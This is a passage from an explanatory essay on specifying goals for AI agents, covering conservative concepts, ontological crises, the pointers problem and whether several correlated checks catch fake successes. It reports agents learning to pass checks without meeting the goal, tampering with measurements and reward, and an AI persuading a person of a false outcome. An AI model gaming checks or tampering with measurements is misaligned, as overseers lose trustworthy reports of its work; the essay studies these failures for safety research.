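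- A second signal could mark fake successes during part of the training, in the hope that the agent learns to avoid them in general. Yudkowsky suspects that it might learn only not to interfere with the reward itself. If somebody else interfered with the button, it might not go on pursuing apricots.

The research organisation ARC works on a more technical version of the first step, finding the right cause inside a model. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* aims to pick out moving patterns called gliders in a simple grid world by searching for the reason certain outputs of a model are correlated. ARC suggests that the same idea could in principle identify a strawberry in a model of fundamental physics. This work is far from being usable in a kitchen robot, but it addresses the right question, because a real strawberry and a picture of one can produce the same readings for different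 reasons.

### Staying close to the examples

Another remedy is to read the examples cautiously, since they leave the concept open. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* defines a *conservative concept* as one that is simple but includes as little as possible. In its example, a teacher says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are instances of a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 aren't. "All odd numbers" fits, but it also includes −1 and numbers far larger than any example. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" includes only nine numbers, and "primes from 3 to 19" includes seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the most cautious, but it is just a list and can never include anything new.

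The hope is that if all the good examples are ordinary edible strawberries, a conservative concept will exclude most of the dangerous ones, so nobody has to think of every poison and show the AI a labelled example of each. The concept's boundary has to go around the causes of the images, because a poisoned strawberry can look exactly like a safe one. The agent's plans can be conservative too. If the strawberries in the examples came from a supermarket, the agent would buy one there, and it would ask a person before taking any unusual step.

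If the agent accepts only results close to the examples, it will reject some real successes. That seems acceptable for a one-off errand, where any ordinary strawberry will do, but less so for a task such as finding a new medicine. Closeness also depends on how much weight each feature gets, which was also a problem with templates.

A strong search can cause trouble even inside a narrow boundary. If the agent also wants the strawberry to be as cheap or as quick to get as possible, it may pick the strangest thing that still qualifies. A commenter on Arbital proposes that the agent make whatever is most *likely* to be an instance of the concept, rather than whatever a learned measure rates as most typical. This sounds safer but requires a good estimate of what people might mean by the word, which the examples failed to provide.

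### When the agent's model of the world changes

Attaching a goal to a cause in the agent's model creates a further problem if the agent later replaces the model. Suppose an agent learns classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, its goal may refer to nothing in the new model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*, using "ontology" for the model an agent predicts with, including the things and states it contains.

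A goal about observations would avoid the crisis, because the agent's possible observations stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because a reward signal is only a proxy for the change people want.

He proposes translating states of the new model into states of the old one, then applying the old goal. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five positions. A program searches for a translation in each direction, so that each model predicts the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. The best result translates the new right end into the old right end, so the goal carries over. The new middle position becomes the old second position with a probability of about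 0.503 and the old third with a probability of about 0.496.

The goal in this example is easy to check because the agent can see when it is at the right-hand end. Suppose it had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions instead. Under de Blanc's translation, the fourth of the five positions would satisfy that goal completely, and the middle one would satisfy it to a degree of 0.496. Before the translation, the goal was either met or not met. A degree of 0.496 may be good enough for choosing where to walk, but it doesn't settle whether an agent in the middle has succeeded.

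De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) covers the broader task of extending a concept sensibly to new situations. For example, an AI that can recognise hot dogs might encounter a new combination of sausage and bread.

### The pointers problem

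The person who sets the goal may have a different model of the world than the agent does. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that what people value depends mostly on *latent variables*, things they infer using their models rather than observe. For instance, he wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy to him. He might want someone who went missing ten years ago to be living a good life, even though he may never find out.

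An agent that tries to help a person by using that person's model of the world inherits the model's mistakes and predicts badly, but a better model may not contain the variables the person cares about. An extreme case is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means here.

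The two identical slices in the fridge are an everyday example. A model that tracked every molecule could predict exactly how both slices will dry out and still have no variable for who owns each one, and better sensors wouldn't add that variable.

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Abram Demski notes that people talk about depression as one hidden thing, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. An AI with this more detailed model might have no single variable to reduce. Demski thinks Wentworth's suggestion of translating between the models is nearly right, but there may be no good translation, and in that case the AI shouldn't simply settle for the least bad one.

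Demski would rather start from the person's own standards. The person can have reasons to believe that the AI's estimates of depression track the truth better than hers do, just as she might trust a distinguished psychiatrist's judgement over her own. It matters that the standard is truth rather than agreement with her, because an AI that only had to agree with her could convince her that the depression was cured. This seems a better target than translation, but it relies heavily on her reasons for trusting the AI, and those reasons also come from observations.

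### Would several checks be enough?

A practical engineer might reply that getting a mug into a cupboard doesn't require solving all this. If one camera can't distinguish a mug inside the cupboard from one in front of it, the owner can add another camera. She can also use several detectors and accept an attempt only if every detector reports success.

Requiring more than one detector to accept an attempt can make a pass more reliable. Suppose the robot succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts, and two detectors each have the original error rates but make their mistakes independently. The two detectors both accept an attempt in 81 percent of successes and only 0.25 percent of failures, so 77 percent of the attempts that pass are real successes, compared with 15 percent for one detector. With three such detectors, 98 percent of the attempts that pass are real successes, but 27 percent of successes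 are rejected.

Agreement between checks is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two responses was better. The errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three of the strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 even though they come from different companies. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict.

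If the errors of the owner's two detectors were correlated that strongly, 2.9 percent of failures would pass both, instead of 0.25 percent, and only 23 percent of the attempts that passed would be real successes. The correlation figure comes from a different task, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a second check by a similar model may add little.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Together, the models provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Answers were marked against the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings. Using a different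 kind of judge may not make the errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that their errors were correlated too.

In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding five smaller models to a panel of six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from about 1.9. But on the same examples, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three strongest models alone.

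Checks that gather different evidence have done better. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes tests for coding agents that query the running program instead of its configuration files, which brings the check closer to what the user cares about. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned during training to pass one check without meeting the goal, and adding a second check of a different kind stopped it. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that weaker models can improve checks enough to make stronger agents less successful at exploiting them.

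These results show that people can fix the gaps they find. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) warns that this isn't enough by itself, because as agents improve, they may discover shortcuts that are hard to anticipate. Several measurements can also fail together if the agent can influence all of them, the situation studied in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Even if checks err independently on ordinary failures, that is weak evidence that they will catch an agent searching for the rare failure they all accept.

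In the kitchen, the engineer can deal with this by making sure that putting the mug away is the easiest way to satisfy the checks, even if they can still be satisfied falsely. A scale under the shelf would probably help the owner more than a second vision-language model, because a misleading camera angle doesn't affect it. A bag of sugar would satisfy the scale, and a mug in front of the cupboard would satisfy the camera. To satisfy both falsely, the robot would have to put the sugar in the cupboard and leave the mug outside, which is more work than putting the mug away.
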